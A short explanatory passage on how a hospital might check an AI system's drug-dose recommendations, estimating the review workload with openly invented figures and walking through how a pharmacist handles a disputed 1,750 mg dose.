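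The workload looks manageable with invented but plausible numbers. Of 10,000 recommendations a year, suppose the tests stop 150, the system marks 200 as uncertain, and 50 concern patients outside its tested group. The hospital also audits 300 at random and checks all 100 or so for patients with unstable kidney function. At ten minutes each, these roughly 800 reviews take about 133 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for reviewing everything. More than nine in ten recommendations go ahead without anyone recalculating the dose.

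Under this procedure, the pharmacist who would have given 1,000 mg doesn't have to decide whether to trust herself or the system. If the date test shows that the system used a kidney result from before the operation, she pauses the dose, gets a new result and reruns the system, which may then recommend a dose close to hers. If the recommended 1,750 mg passes every test and she knows of nothing the system missed, she gives it, notes that she would have given less, and asks for an early blood test.
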